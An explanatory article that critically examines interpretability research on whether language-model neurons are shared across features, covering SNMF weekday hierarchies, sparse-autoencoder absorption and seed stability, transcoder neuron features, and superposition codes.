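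Comparing the days with randomly chosen features gives better evidence than comparing their overlap with m²/d would. If a few very active neurons were part of every feature, the days would have overlapped with the random features too, and they mostly didn't. But this comparison can't show whether the days share neurons because of their meaning or their grammar. Attributing the overlap to meaning would require the days to overlap more with one another than with words that appear in similar places, such as the names of months.

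Shafran and colleagues conclude that all the days share a core of neurons and that each day also has neurons of its own. The heatmap can't establish this, because it only compares two features at a time. Suppose Monday used neurons 1 and 2, Tuesday used 2 and 3, and Wednesday used 1 and 3. Every pair of days would share a neuron, yet no neuron would belong to all three days, and no day would have a neuron to itself.

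Their next experiment does show that a core exists in at least one model, because they identify it and intervene on it. In GPT-2 Large, they found the neurons that belong to all seven day features (core neurons) and those that belong to only one of the seven (exclusive neurons). Finding even one core neuron would be remarkable if SNMF had chosen neurons at random. GPT-2 Large has 5,120 neurons per layer, so if each day's feature contained a random 5% of them, the expected number in all seven would be 5,120 × 0.05⁷, or about 0.000004. Exclusive neurons are much less surprising, because with the same random 5% we would expect 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of each day's neurons to be exclusive to it.

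Shafran and colleagues gave the model the prompt "I think that", amplified one set of neurons at a time, and measured how much the logit of each day's name changed. A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts all the scores into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 makes that token about 2.7 times as likely relative to every other token.

Amplifying the core neurons raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. The table summarises the results for the exclusive neurons, with averages and differences calculated from the individual results that Shafran and colleagues report.

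| Exclusive neurons amplified | Change for that day | Average change for the other six days | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +2.0 | −0.8 | 2.8 |
| Tuesday | +0.5 | −2.7 | 3.2 |
| Wednesday | +2.5 | −3.1 | 5.6 |
| Thursday | +4.5 | −0.6 | 5.1 |
| Friday | +1.3 | −2.4 | 3.7 |
| Saturday | +2.4 | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| Sunday | +2.6 | −1.2 | 3.8 |

In every row, amplifying a day's neurons raised that day more than any other. If the winner in each row were random, the probability of the right day coming first all seven times would be 1 in 823,543. Of the 42 changes to other days, 40 were negative. The two exceptions were small, with Thursday's neurons raising Wednesday by 0.6 and Saturday's raising Sunday by 0.7.

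If the effects of the two sets add up, the sets could work together as Shafran and colleagues propose. The core neurons would raise Monday by 5.8 and Tuesday by 5.7. Monday's exclusive neurons would raise Monday by another 2.0 and lower Tuesday by 0.8, leaving Monday 2.9 ahead. This is like network A in the earlier example, where one neuron wrote "day" and another wrote which day. In a real model, later layers could make the combined effect quite different from the sum.

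The results for the core neurons are harder to interpret than those for the exclusive neurons. The published results cover only the names of the days. If the core neurons also raised the logits of "January" and "yesterday" by 5, they would represent time in general. If they raised every token's logit by 5, they would have no effect on the probabilities, which depend only on differences between logits. The exclusive neurons don't have this problem, since their results include a difference between one day and the others.

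The experiment also lacks a control with randomly chosen neurons. Shafran and colleagues could have amplified random groups of the same size, at the same strength, and checked how often all seven days rose together. This might happen fairly often, because the model uses the names of the days in similar ways, so a change that raises one will tend to raise the others. The seven increases are therefore not independent pieces of evidence. A stricter control would use neurons that are normally as active as the core neurons, since the core neurons may have unusually large effects when amplified.

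Amplifying a set of neurons can show that they are able to make the model output "Monday", but not that the model depends on them. The amplified activations may be stronger than any that occur naturally, and the model may have other ways to produce the same output. To test whether it depends on the core neurons, we would need to remove them on text where the next word should be the name of a day. If the model still assigned higher probability to the names of days than to other words, it would not need the core neurons for that task.

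The experiment is also limited by its prompt, "I think that", which mentions no day and requires no calculation with days. For the model to be reusing the core neurons, their output would have to help in the same way when the text is about Monday as when it is about Tuesday. The experiment shows what the core neurons do as a group in a neutral context, which makes reuse plausible but doesn't test it on text about either day.

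### Do broader features contain narrower ones?

The days of the week are a convenient example, but a single hierarchy could be unusual, so Shafran and colleagues ran a larger test. They started from 50 everyday nouns and used ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense relations, to find narrower concepts related to each, such as a tire, which is part of a car. Another language model wrote five sentences for each narrower concept, 873 in all.

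They extracted 500 features from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, then factorized these into 200 broader ones. They call a broader feature the parent of any narrower feature, or child, that makes up at least 2.5% of it, compared with the 0.2% each would make up if all 500 contributed equally. Llama-3.1-8B had 93 parents with at least two children, and Gemma-2-2B had 67.

The test compares the tokens that parent and child features promote. Shafran and colleagues amplified each feature separately on 20 prompts and listed the tokens whose logits rose most. They then pooled the top 10 tokens from each of a parent's children and calculated what they call coverage, the fraction of these tokens that were also in the parent's top 50. As a control, they repeated the calculation with randomly chosen features in place of the related ones.

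| | Real parents and children | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.37 | 0.00 |

Children of the same parent shared almost no top tokens, which suggests they represent different concepts. Shafran and colleagues regard these results as strong evidence that the hierarchies exist in the model's activity and are not artifacts of SNMF.

Real parents clearly resemble their own children more than they resemble random features, but this could follow from how SNMF creates the parents. It uses the formula from the first step of the method, with the 500 narrower features in table A instead of activations. Each parent is therefore a weighted sum of narrower features before the method discards small weights and makes its final adjustments. If each narrower feature contributes to at most one parent, that sum includes only the parent's own children, all with positive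 weights.

A weighted sum of features writes the same weighted sum of their output directions to the residual stream. Suppose one child raises the logits of ten tokens by 3, another does the same for ten different tokens, and the parent is the average of the two. If later layers passed these effects on without distorting them, the parent would raise the logits of all 20 tokens by 1.5. All 20 would be in its top 50, so coverage would be 1 even if the two children were chosen at random from unrelated topics.

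Coverage would also be high if the child features shared no neurons. For example, a child made of neurons 1 and 2 and another made of neurons 3 and 4 would give a parent made of all four. We therefore can't use high coverage to tell whether child features share neurons, even though the hierarchy is supposed to explain shared neurons.

The measured coverage is well below 1, and there are several possible reasons. SNMF removes most of a parent's neurons when it keeps only the largest weights, and later layers may not simply add the effects of different neurons together. A parent with many children may also have too few top tokens to cover all of theirs. For example, six children with no top tokens in common have 60 between them, but the parent has only 50. Still, when SNMF combines groups of neurons, the combination keeps a good part of what each group did separately, even after later layers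 have processed it.

Shafran and colleagues also checked whether a single child might account for most of a parent's coverage. They averaged the coverage of each child and got 0.47 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B, almost the same as the combined coverage. But when children have no top tokens in common, the two numbers must be equal. If a parent covered all ten of one child's top tokens and none of another's, the combined coverage would be 10 out of 20, or 0.5, and the average of 1 and 0 would also be 0.5. The check therefore can't detect whether one child accounts for most of the coverage. Publishing the coverage of each parent's best and worst child would make this visible.

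A fairer control would create artificial parents by combining randomly chosen features, using the same weights and the same limit on the number of neurons as the real parents, and then measure coverage between each artificial parent and the features used to make it. If artificial parents also scored around 0.46 in Llama-3.1-8B, adding features together would explain the original result. If they scored much lower, the real children would have something in common that makes their effects easier to combine.

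Finding the broad and narrow features independently would be better still. One could extract broad features from one set of sentences and narrow features from another, match them by the concepts they respond to, and then compare their neurons and the tokens they promote. Neither set would be built from the other, so a match in neurons and promoted tokens would be evidence about the model. The same procedure could test the weekday result by checking whether a "day" feature found in one set of sentences contains the neurons that the Monday and Tuesday features share in another.

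## Could the sharing come from the method that finds the features?

Some of the sharing could come from the method. We can often describe the same neuron activity equally accurately as a sum of features that share neurons or of features that share none. The result then depends on the decomposition's settings and random starting point, so the number of features a neuron takes part in partly reflects the method. To find the part that reflects the model, researchers have repeated decompositions from different starting points and compared the learned features with individual neurons.

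### One set of activations, several participation counts

In the three-neuron example of SNMF, neuron 1 took part in both features. Three features that share no neurons also reproduce the same activity.

| | Weights | Amount on "Monday" | Amount on "Tuesday" | Amount on "weekdays" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With sharing** | | | | |
| Monday | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Tuesday | (2, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
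| **Without sharing** | | | | |
| Day | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Monday | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Tuesday | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both versions give activations of (4, 2, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (4, 1, 1) on the three tokens. They match because the amount of "day" always equals the sum of the amounts of "Monday" and "Tuesday".

The same rewriting may apply to the core of neurons that Shafran and colleagues found in all seven weekday features. Let **z**_day be the weights of a group of "day" neurons, **z**₁ to **z**₇ the weights of the neurons specific to each day, and y the amount of each feature on a given token. If the day group is active exactly when some weekday is, and in proportion to it, then y_day = Σᵢ yᵢ and

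**z**_day y_day + Σᵢ **z**ᵢ yᵢ = Σᵢ (**z**_day + **z**ᵢ) yᵢ

The eight features on the left share no neurons, while the seven on the right all contain the day group. A day neuron has a participation count of 1 on the left and 7 on the right, but its activations, its write vector and the effect of removing it from the model are the same on both sides.

We could also choose a version in between, moving half of the day group's weight into each weekday feature and leaving a "day" feature active at half strength. The reconstruction would still be exact, and each day neuron would take part in all eight features.

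In general, if a decomposition approximates the activations as ZY, with the features' weights in Z and their amounts in Y, then any invertible table R gives another decomposition with the same result:

ZY = (ZR)(R⁻¹Y)

R mixes the features' weights, and R⁻¹ adjusts the amounts to compensate. In the weekday case, R adds the day group's weights to each weekday feature, and R⁻¹ subtracts the weekday amounts from the day amount. The day amount is then zero, so we can drop the day feature. SNMF requires the amounts in Y to be nonnegative, which rules out many choices of R but not this one.

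Text that names no weekday can narrow the choice. A phrase such as "the following day" might activate the day group alone. The weekday features couldn't reproduce that, so the decomposition would need a day feature. But it could still include the day group in all seven weekday features and use the day feature only for text that names no weekday. A better test is whether the day neurons and the Monday neurons activate in the same proportions across all text about Monday. If the proportions vary, separate features will reconstruct the activity better than a merged feature with fixed weights.

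### What decides between equally accurate descriptions?

When two descriptions are equally accurate, which one the method finds depends on its other constraints. A penalty on the number of active features favours sharing, because "Monday" needs only one feature if that feature includes the day group, and two if the day group is a separate feature. A penalty on total activity also favours sharing. If every feature must have length 1, and the day and Monday groups contribute equally, the total activity on "Monday" is 2 with separate features and 1.41 with a merged one.

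A penalty on the number of weights has the opposite effect and favors separate features over merged ones. With 100 day neurons and 20 more for each weekday, eight separate features (one for days in general and one for each weekday) need 240 weights, while seven merged features need 840.

SNMF has neither penalty, but it fixes the number of features and the number of neurons each feature keeps. With Shafran and colleagues' settings for Llama-3.1-8B, a feature keeps about 143 neurons, so merged features of 120 neurons would fit. Merging would also free one feature to reduce the error elsewhere. With a limit of 100 neurons, each merged feature would lose 20, and the separate version would reconstruct the activity better. The two settings therefore affect which features overlap, as well as the average participation count.

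Amplifying the core neurons raised the logits of all seven days. This result holds whether we call those neurons a "day" feature or the shared part of seven weekday features, because the experiment intervened on the neurons themselves.

### Splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders

SAEs penalise feature activity, so we should expect them to move shared content into specific features, an effect called absorption. A general feature, such as "day", stops responding to some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific feature, such as "Monday", already includes its contribution on those inputs.

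In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption can lower an SAE's training loss without making its reconstruction any worse. Shi and colleagues give a version of the proof that needs only two features. Let **w**₁ be the direction for "day" and **w**₂ a perpendicular direction for "Monday", which appears only when "day" does. For any δ between 0 and 1, the SAE can use these directions:

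| | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| "Day" feature | **w**₁ − δ**w**₂ | **w**₁ |
| "Monday" feature | **w**₂ | **w**₂ + δ**w**₁ |

On text about a day other than Monday, the "day" feature has an activity of 1 and writes **w**₁. On text about Monday, the "day" feature has an activity of 1 − δ and the "Monday" feature has an activity of 1. Together they write (1 − δ)**w**₁ + **w**₂ + δ**w**₁, which equals **w**₁ + **w**₂ for any δ. But their total activity is 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the "day" feature is inactive on Monday and the "Monday" feature writes both directions.

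If **w**₁ and **w**₂ stand for separate groups of neurons, this SAE will show "day" and "Monday" sharing neurons even though the original features share none. Shi and colleagues caution that the proof compares only solutions of this form, so it doesn't show that the best possible SAE absorbs features. The proof also allows the written directions to have any length, but requiring length 1 wouldn't remove the incentive to absorb features, since the total activity on Monday would still fall from 2 to 1.41.

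Chanin and colleagues found a case of absorption in Gemma-2-2B, which Shi and colleagues describe. One SAE feature responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short", which had its own feature. Removing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "begins with S" direction from the "short" feature. Across many SAEs, they measured average absorption rates of up to about 35%, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Those rates come from one spelling task and depend on three thresholds the researchers set by hand.

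A related problem is splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. These may all contain the same neurons, which raises the neurons' participation counts. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions, where the right number of features was known to be two. But a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best two-feature dictionary over a wide range of penalty strengths.

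Dictionaries that are too small make the opposite error and merge features that tend to occur together. If a small dictionary merged "Monday" and "Tuesday", a neuron that takes part in both would appear in one feature instead of two.

Shafran and colleagues see splitting more favourably, as the reverse of the merging that produced their weekday hierarchy. They think it reflects how the model combines groups of neurons and isn't necessarily a by-product of training the SAE. Shi and colleagues report a result from Leask and colleagues that fits this view. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of an SAE for GPT-2, and could explain 55% of the variation in those directions with about four smaller parts per direction.

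Many learned features share parts. This may be because the model combines those parts, or because a sparsity penalty rewards features that contain several parts at once. The experiment with two clusters shows that features can split even when the data contain no finer structure. To support the first explanation, researchers would need to show that the narrower features have different effects on the model.

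### Do the same features appear in a second run?

If a decomposition finds the model's own features, it should find them again from a different random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. For an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They also found that features depended on the seed in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several kinds of SAE.

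Even at the same level of sparsity, SAEs that use ReLU and penalise total activity were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each input and set the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activity, but that we shouldn't treat its features as a complete list of those the model uses.

Some results show more agreement between SAEs. Shi and colleagues report that when Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs with 3,072 features each, 94% of the features in the first had a close match in the second. Dictionary size may partly explain the higher agreement, since larger dictionaries have agreed less in other experiments.

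Shi and colleagues also describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features had weak effects individually, but as a group they occupied roughly the same few dimensions in every run. The runs apparently captured the same information but divided it among features differently, much as R does in the equation above. An unstable set of features can therefore draw on a stable set of neurons, even if the neurons' participation counts change from run to run.

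SNMF also starts from random numbers, and Shafran and colleagues compare several ways of initialising it. But they score features by how well the features detect and steer concepts, and those scores could stay the same even if the shared neurons changed. One run might return seven overlapping weekday features and another eight separate ones, and both might score well. For the weekday result, we would need to know whether the core contains the same neurons in every run.

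### Learned features that copy single neurons

Transcoders offer another way to test whether the sharing comes from the model or the method, because their training objective doesn't refer to the layer's neurons. If their features still line up with neurons, that is evidence that the neurons are meaningful units of the layer's computation.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both have a similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. A gated neuron's read direction depends on the sign of its activation, so they compared each feature with the read directions for both signs. Chance can't produce such matches, because in Gemma 3 4B, whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, even the closest neuron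 to a random direction would have a similarity below 0.1.

Plotting the two similarities for every feature showed a distinct cluster of near-copies in most of the 13 published transcoders. The cluster's edge varied from 0.6 to 0.9, so the exact number of neuron features depends on the threshold. The table shows the share of neuron features in eight of these transcoders.

| Model | Share of features, two-thirds of the way through the model (threshold 0.6) | Share of feature activity in the same layer | Average share of activity in the second half of the model (threshold 0.7) |
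|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% | 25% |

Neuron features are active over ten times as often as other features, so they make up a larger share of the activity than of the dictionary. With the stricter threshold, they accounted for more than half of the activity in the second half of the model in seven of the 13 transcoders. They were usually less common in early layers.

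In the earlier participation counts, most copied neurons had about two copies, typically one for each sign of the activation, so a transcoder gives most of them a single copy once we treat the signs separately. SNMF can't describe the same layer this way. Even if one neuron accounted for nearly all of a feature, SNMF would fill the rest of the feature's quota with low-weight neurons, and a simple count would treat those as shared.

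Transcoders can also divide one neuron among several features. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at neurons in Gemma 3 4B that respond most strongly at a particular distance from the start of a line of text. One of these neurons had two transcoder features that copied it for the same sign, each responding most strongly at a slightly different distance. The two features may describe the same response.

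#### Neuron features usually return with a new seed

To see which features were stable, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The transcoders in each pair differed only in their seed, and both kept 64 features active per token. They counted a feature as found again if the other transcoder had a feature with a similarity above 0.7 in both directions. The percentages below are calculated from the counts they report.

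| Features in the transcoder | Features found again | Share of those that are neuron features | Neuron features found again | Other features found again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% | 94% | 9% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 74% | 94% | 6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% | 94% | 5% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% | 91% | 1% |

About nine in ten neuron features returned at every transcoder size, while other features rarely did. Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of stable features. That number levelled off near 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer counting each sign separately. Results were similar for SAEs trained on the same layer's output, where 83% of neuron features returned, compared with 1.2% of the others.

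Still, the stable features accounted for only 14% to 30% of the activity in these transcoders. Neuron features alone accounted for 13% to 25%, much less than in the published transcoder for the same model. The share of a layer's activity that appears to come from copies of neurons therefore depends on how researchers train the transcoder.

The conclusion that stable features are mostly neuron features also doesn't hold for every design. Most of the 13 published transcoders use JumpReLU, which activates a feature only when its input passes a learned threshold. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own JumpReLU transcoders with about 262,000 features, they found 67,000 stable features and only 13,000 neuron features. So at least 54,000 features reappeared under a new seed without being copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski list this as a limitation and leave the explanation to future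 research. These features might be groups of neurons that the model uses together, or the training procedure might tend to produce the same features from any starting point.

#### Neuron features respond to changes as the layer does

A transcoder can produce the right output without computing it the way the layer does. The two-neuron toy block turns the input (2, 1) into (1, 5). A single learned feature that reads the direction (0.4, 0.2) and writes (1, 5) gives the same output for that input. But for the input (2, 2), the block gives (0, 8), while the learned feature gives (1.2, 6).

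The Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a layer's output changes when each number in its input changes slightly. Shabalin and Piotrowski used cosine similarity to compare the MLP layer's Jacobian with the transcoder's. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, the same for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the remaining features alone. In late layers, keeping only the most active neurons did at least as well as the full transcoder.

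The definition of a neuron feature explains part of this, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, and a neuron feature closely resembles one of those terms. The low score for the remaining features is more informative, because together they could have produced the right response even though none of them resembles a single neuron. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured only the effects of small changes and did not check whether the results hold for larger ones. They did remove the features that carry addition in Llama-3.1-8B, and only the copies of neurons had a strong effect.

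The researchers also replaced each MLP layer with its most active neurons and a learned correction to the layer's output. This kept the predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, even though the transcoders reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns may therefore have little effect on the model's predictions. The comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly to preserve those predictions.

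#### Many other features stay close to their random start

A third test compared each feature's read direction after training with its random direction before training. In TopK transcoders with about 262,000 features, the median similarity was close to zero for neuron features and 0.48 for other features, many of which were above 0.8. Two random directions in this space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so many features still pointed partly in their starting direction.

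This leftover randomness could also make features look less stable than they are. Suppose two runs learn the same direction, but each feature keeps a similarity of 0.6 with its own random starting direction. The similarity between the two trained features would be only 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, too low to count as a match. Some features that seemed to disappear in the second run may therefore have been learned again with a different random component. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that leftover randomness also makes their definition of a neuron feature less reliable. In the JumpReLU transcoder they checked, most active features had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they copied neurons.

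A transcoder's starting point also affects how closely its features resemble neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the read directions at neurons instead of at random, the share of features whose trained read direction had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and reconstruction was hardly worse. Two transcoders can thus describe a layer about equally well and differ greatly in how much their features resemble neurons. Yet in one transcoder initialized at neurons, 69% of features failed the stricter test that requires both directions to match.

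#### A learned replacement can share neurons that the original did not

Shabalin and Piotrowski also ran an experiment in which they knew the correct units. They trained student MLP layers to imitate one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The students used the same type of neuron as the original, so a student with all 10,240 neurons could in principle have copied the layer exactly. It reproduced only 72.6% of the original neurons at the 0.7 threshold. Students with a half, a quarter and an eighth as many neurons reproduced 28.2%, 6.3% and 0.9%. If a student fails to reproduce a neuron, that is therefore only weak evidence that the neuron doesn't matter.

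In the student with 2,560 neurons, no neuron closely matched the original layer's neuron that fires on opening parentheses. Instead, student neurons for dashes, commas, line breaks and digits together approximated its output. The dash neuron contributed most, and it also reproduced part of what several other original neurons did. Anyone who studied only the student would find one neuron serving several functions that separate neurons serve in the original layer.

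A student with fewer neurons than the original has to reuse its neurons, whereas most transcoders have many more features than the layer has neurons. But the experiment shows that sharing in a learned replacement doesn't have to come from the model it imitates.

### Concepts that single neurons miss

Shabalin and Piotrowski give several reasons why reading a layer's neurons directly would miss something. If neurons were enough to describe the layer, we could avoid these problems by reading them.

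Neurons are harder to interpret at lower activations. This was tested by giving a language model ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, which it then had to use to match a further passage to the right unit. A neuron that seems to represent a single concept when strongly active may do something else when weakly active. This also limits the findings about neuron features, since Shabalin and Piotrowski mostly study strong activations. They suspect that weaker activity can be just as interpretable but did not test this.

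Two-word phrases are another gap, as the earlier results for Gemma 3 4B showed. For Qwen 3 4B, the result depended on how Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the transcoder. One version found matching features for 21.7% of the phrases and a plainer version for only 2.6%, although both separated the phrases from similar text about equally well. The researchers are unsure how far the original model represents the concepts that transcoders find this way.

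Neurons may also be more specific in other architectures. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks and activates only a few for each token, so it can have many more neurons. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons matched 20.1% of the phrases. The 13 transcoders in the main comparison cover only conventional models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and the text was mostly English.

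Features that don't copy neurons still seem to depend on them. When a feature in the published transcoder for Gemma 3 4B was active, the neuron closest to it was among the layer's 128 most active neurons 63% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. At least one of the next three closest neurons was among them 75% of the time. These features might each combine a few neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski also consider that some may combine dozens or hundreds, and they have no good way to interpret such combinations.

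#### Three neurons and the word "red"

In the clearest example of such a combination, a prompt asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word "красное" ("red"). In layer 22, three active neurons each covered part of the concept, and no neuron was dedicated to it.

| Neuron | What activates it | Activation on this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 7405 | Names of colours and the word "color" | 8.00 |
| 5039 | "Red", "transparent" and related words | 5.31 |
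| 10102 | Similar-sounding fragments, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy" | 1.40 |

Ablations and the connections between components suggested that neurons 7405 and 5039 together write a direction that helps the model predict "red". One is a colour neuron, which excludes "transparency", and the other is for "red" and "transparent", which excludes most other colours, so the combination is more specific than either neuron alone.

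Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked at two transcoders. In the published one, the only relevant features were copies of the three neurons, and the copy of neuron 5039 also responded to both "red" and "transparent". Their own TopK transcoder had several features whose strongest examples contained only the word "red". One was a copy of neuron 10102, and two others combined neurons. They could approximate the write direction of one of these as

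0.68 × neuron 5039 + 0.38 × neuron 7405 + 0.15 × neuron 10100 + 0.09 × neuron 4137

where neurons 10100 and 4137 respond to fragments such as "rid" and the letter R. This combination had a similarity of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The other feature combined neurons 5039 and 7405 in more equal proportions, along with neurons 10102 and 10100.

The two "red" features also picked out coherent groups among neuron 5039's activations. In a plot of the words that activated the neuron most strongly, "red" formed one group, and two other features covered a group about openness and fairness and a group about visibility. The transcoder had therefore separated uses that the neuron combined. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this weak evidence because it comes from one prompt and an older transcoder that they trained at a different point in the model.

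The number of features that involve neuron 5039 depends on which transcoder we use. The published transcoder had a single copy of the neuron among the features relevant to this prompt, while the researchers' own transcoder had at least four features closer to it than to any other neuron. Two of these were "red" features active at the same time, so they may be one concept that the method split. The other two reflect the model itself, because neuron 5039 fires on words about transparency and visibility whichever transcoder we use.

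## Why would one neuron serve unrelated concepts?

A neuron may respond to both "red" and "transparent" for several reasons. The network may have too few neurons to give each concept its own. Training may have put the two concepts on one neuron by accident, or the concepts may have something in common that people haven't noticed. More than one of these explanations can be true in the same network, each for different neurons, but they make different predictions about the concepts that share a neuron.

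| Account | Why the concepts share a neuron | What we should expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Packing | The network represents more features than it has neurons | The concepts are unrelated and rarely occur together |
| Accident | Random initial weights put them on the same neuron, and training left them there | The concepts are unrelated, there are neurons to spare, and another training run pairs different concepts |
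| Rotation | The feature directions don't line up with the neurons | Several neurons respond to the same features, and a change of axes separates the features completely |
| Common function | The neuron detects something that the concepts share | Other inputs with the same property activate it too, and similar groupings appear in other training runs |

### More features than neurons

In a space with *d* dimensions, at most *d* directions can all be perpendicular to one another. If a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of the others. Shi and colleagues define superposition as the case where feature directions overlap but a single decoder (a rule for estimating the features from the activity) can still read each feature to within a stated error.

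The simplest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the network stores only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. A linear decoder can explain at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A decoder with a ReLU estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). These estimates are correct unless both features are on, so the unexplained share of each feature's variance is p/(1 − p), which is 11% when p = 0.1 and 1% when p = 0.01. A gated neuron could work like this, activating positively for one concept and negatively for another.

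A network can represent more features with the same neurons if each feature uses a combination of them. For example, four neurons can represent six features if each feature uses a different pair.

| Feature | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 and 2 |
| Citations | 1 and 3 |
| HTTP requests | 1 and 4 |
| Dialogue | 2 and 3 |
| Python code | 2 and 4 |
| Recipes | 3 and 4 |

Each feature adds 1 to the activation of both its neurons. To read a feature, a later neuron adds the two activations, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it responds only if both neurons are on. On Korean text the four activations are (1, 1, 0, 0). The neuron that reads Korean gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The one that reads citations gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the other four also get 0 or less. The code works as well for any other single feature.

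This scheme fails if a page contains both Korean text and recipes. The activations are then (1, 1, 1, 1), and all six readers respond. A better decoder wouldn't help, because citations with Python code, or HTTP requests with dialogue, would produce the same activations. Oddly, the pairs of features that no decoder can tell apart are the ones with no neuron in common. Korean text and citations share a neuron, and together they give (2, 1, 1, 0), which no other pair produces. The simple readers for HTTP requests and dialogue also respond to that pattern by mistake, but a decoder that compared the whole pattern with every possible pair would get it right.

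The number of features a layer can hold depends partly on how its activity is decoded. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear decoder that has to handle every combination of *k* active features needs a layer whose width grows almost as fast as *k*². With a suitable code, a decoder that searches for a small set of features to fit the activity needs a width proportional to *k*, up to a logarithmic factor. It is unclear how much of this searching a transformer's later layers can do.

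Packing is only practical if the features are rare. If each of the six features is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will be on together 0.15% of the time. At 10% each, this rises to 11%. So if packing explains why two concepts share neurons, those concepts should seldom appear in the same place.

Every neuron in this code has a participation count of 3, although Korean text, citations and HTTP requests are unrelated. Removing neuron 1 makes all three features unreadable, because the later neuron that reads each one is left with 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. As in network B, the features depend on the neuron but don't reuse it, because a different later neuron reads each feature.

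### Computing with shared neurons

The code above only stores features that something else has already detected. MLP neurons also have to compute new ones, as the earlier network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons did while sharing neurons between features. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) proposes a mechanism called feature channel coding. Each new feature has a set of neurons, called its code. Every neuron in the code receives all the inputs that the feature depends on and does the same calculation with them.

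Suppose the new features are "a and b", "c and d" and "e and f", where each letter is 1 if true and 0 if false. We assign neurons 1 and 2 to the first feature, neurons 1 and 3 to the second, and neurons 2 and 3 to the third. Neuron 1 then computes ReLU(a + b + c + d − 1), and neurons 2 and 3 apply the same formula to the inputs of their own features.

| True inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Features read as true |
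|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 0 | "a and b" |
| a, c | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| a, c, e | 1 | 1 | 1 | all three |

The network's output is correct in the first two rows. In the second, neuron 1 fires although neither of its features is true, because it responds the same way to "a and b" as to "a and c". This error doesn't affect the output, because every feature needs two neurons and neurons 2 and 3 stay off. In the third row, three inputs from three different features cause three such errors at once, so the network outputs three features that are all false.

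Someone who looked only at neuron 1 would see it fire on a strange mixture of inputs, including some that correspond to no feature. The neuron always computes whether at least two of its inputs are on, but that operation is too general to connect its features in any interesting way, so it would be a mistake to look for a concept that unites the mixture.

Adler and colleagues had already shown in theory that codes of this kind can compute many ANDs accurately. In 2025, they tested whether ordinary training produces such codes. They trained small networks, mostly with a single hidden layer, on Boolean formulas such as "(a and b) or (c and d)". When they sorted the weights into positive, negative and zero, they found the expected patterns much more often than chance would predict. In some networks, they could read the full code from the weights, without recording activations.

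They also made the formulas longer until the networks began to fail. Accuracy broke down when the codes no longer fit, and the networks didn't seem to switch to another method. This is good evidence that networks can learn to use packing to compute, not just to store results. But the evidence comes from tasks where the researchers knew the right features in advance, and Adler and colleagues describe their work on deeper networks as preliminary.

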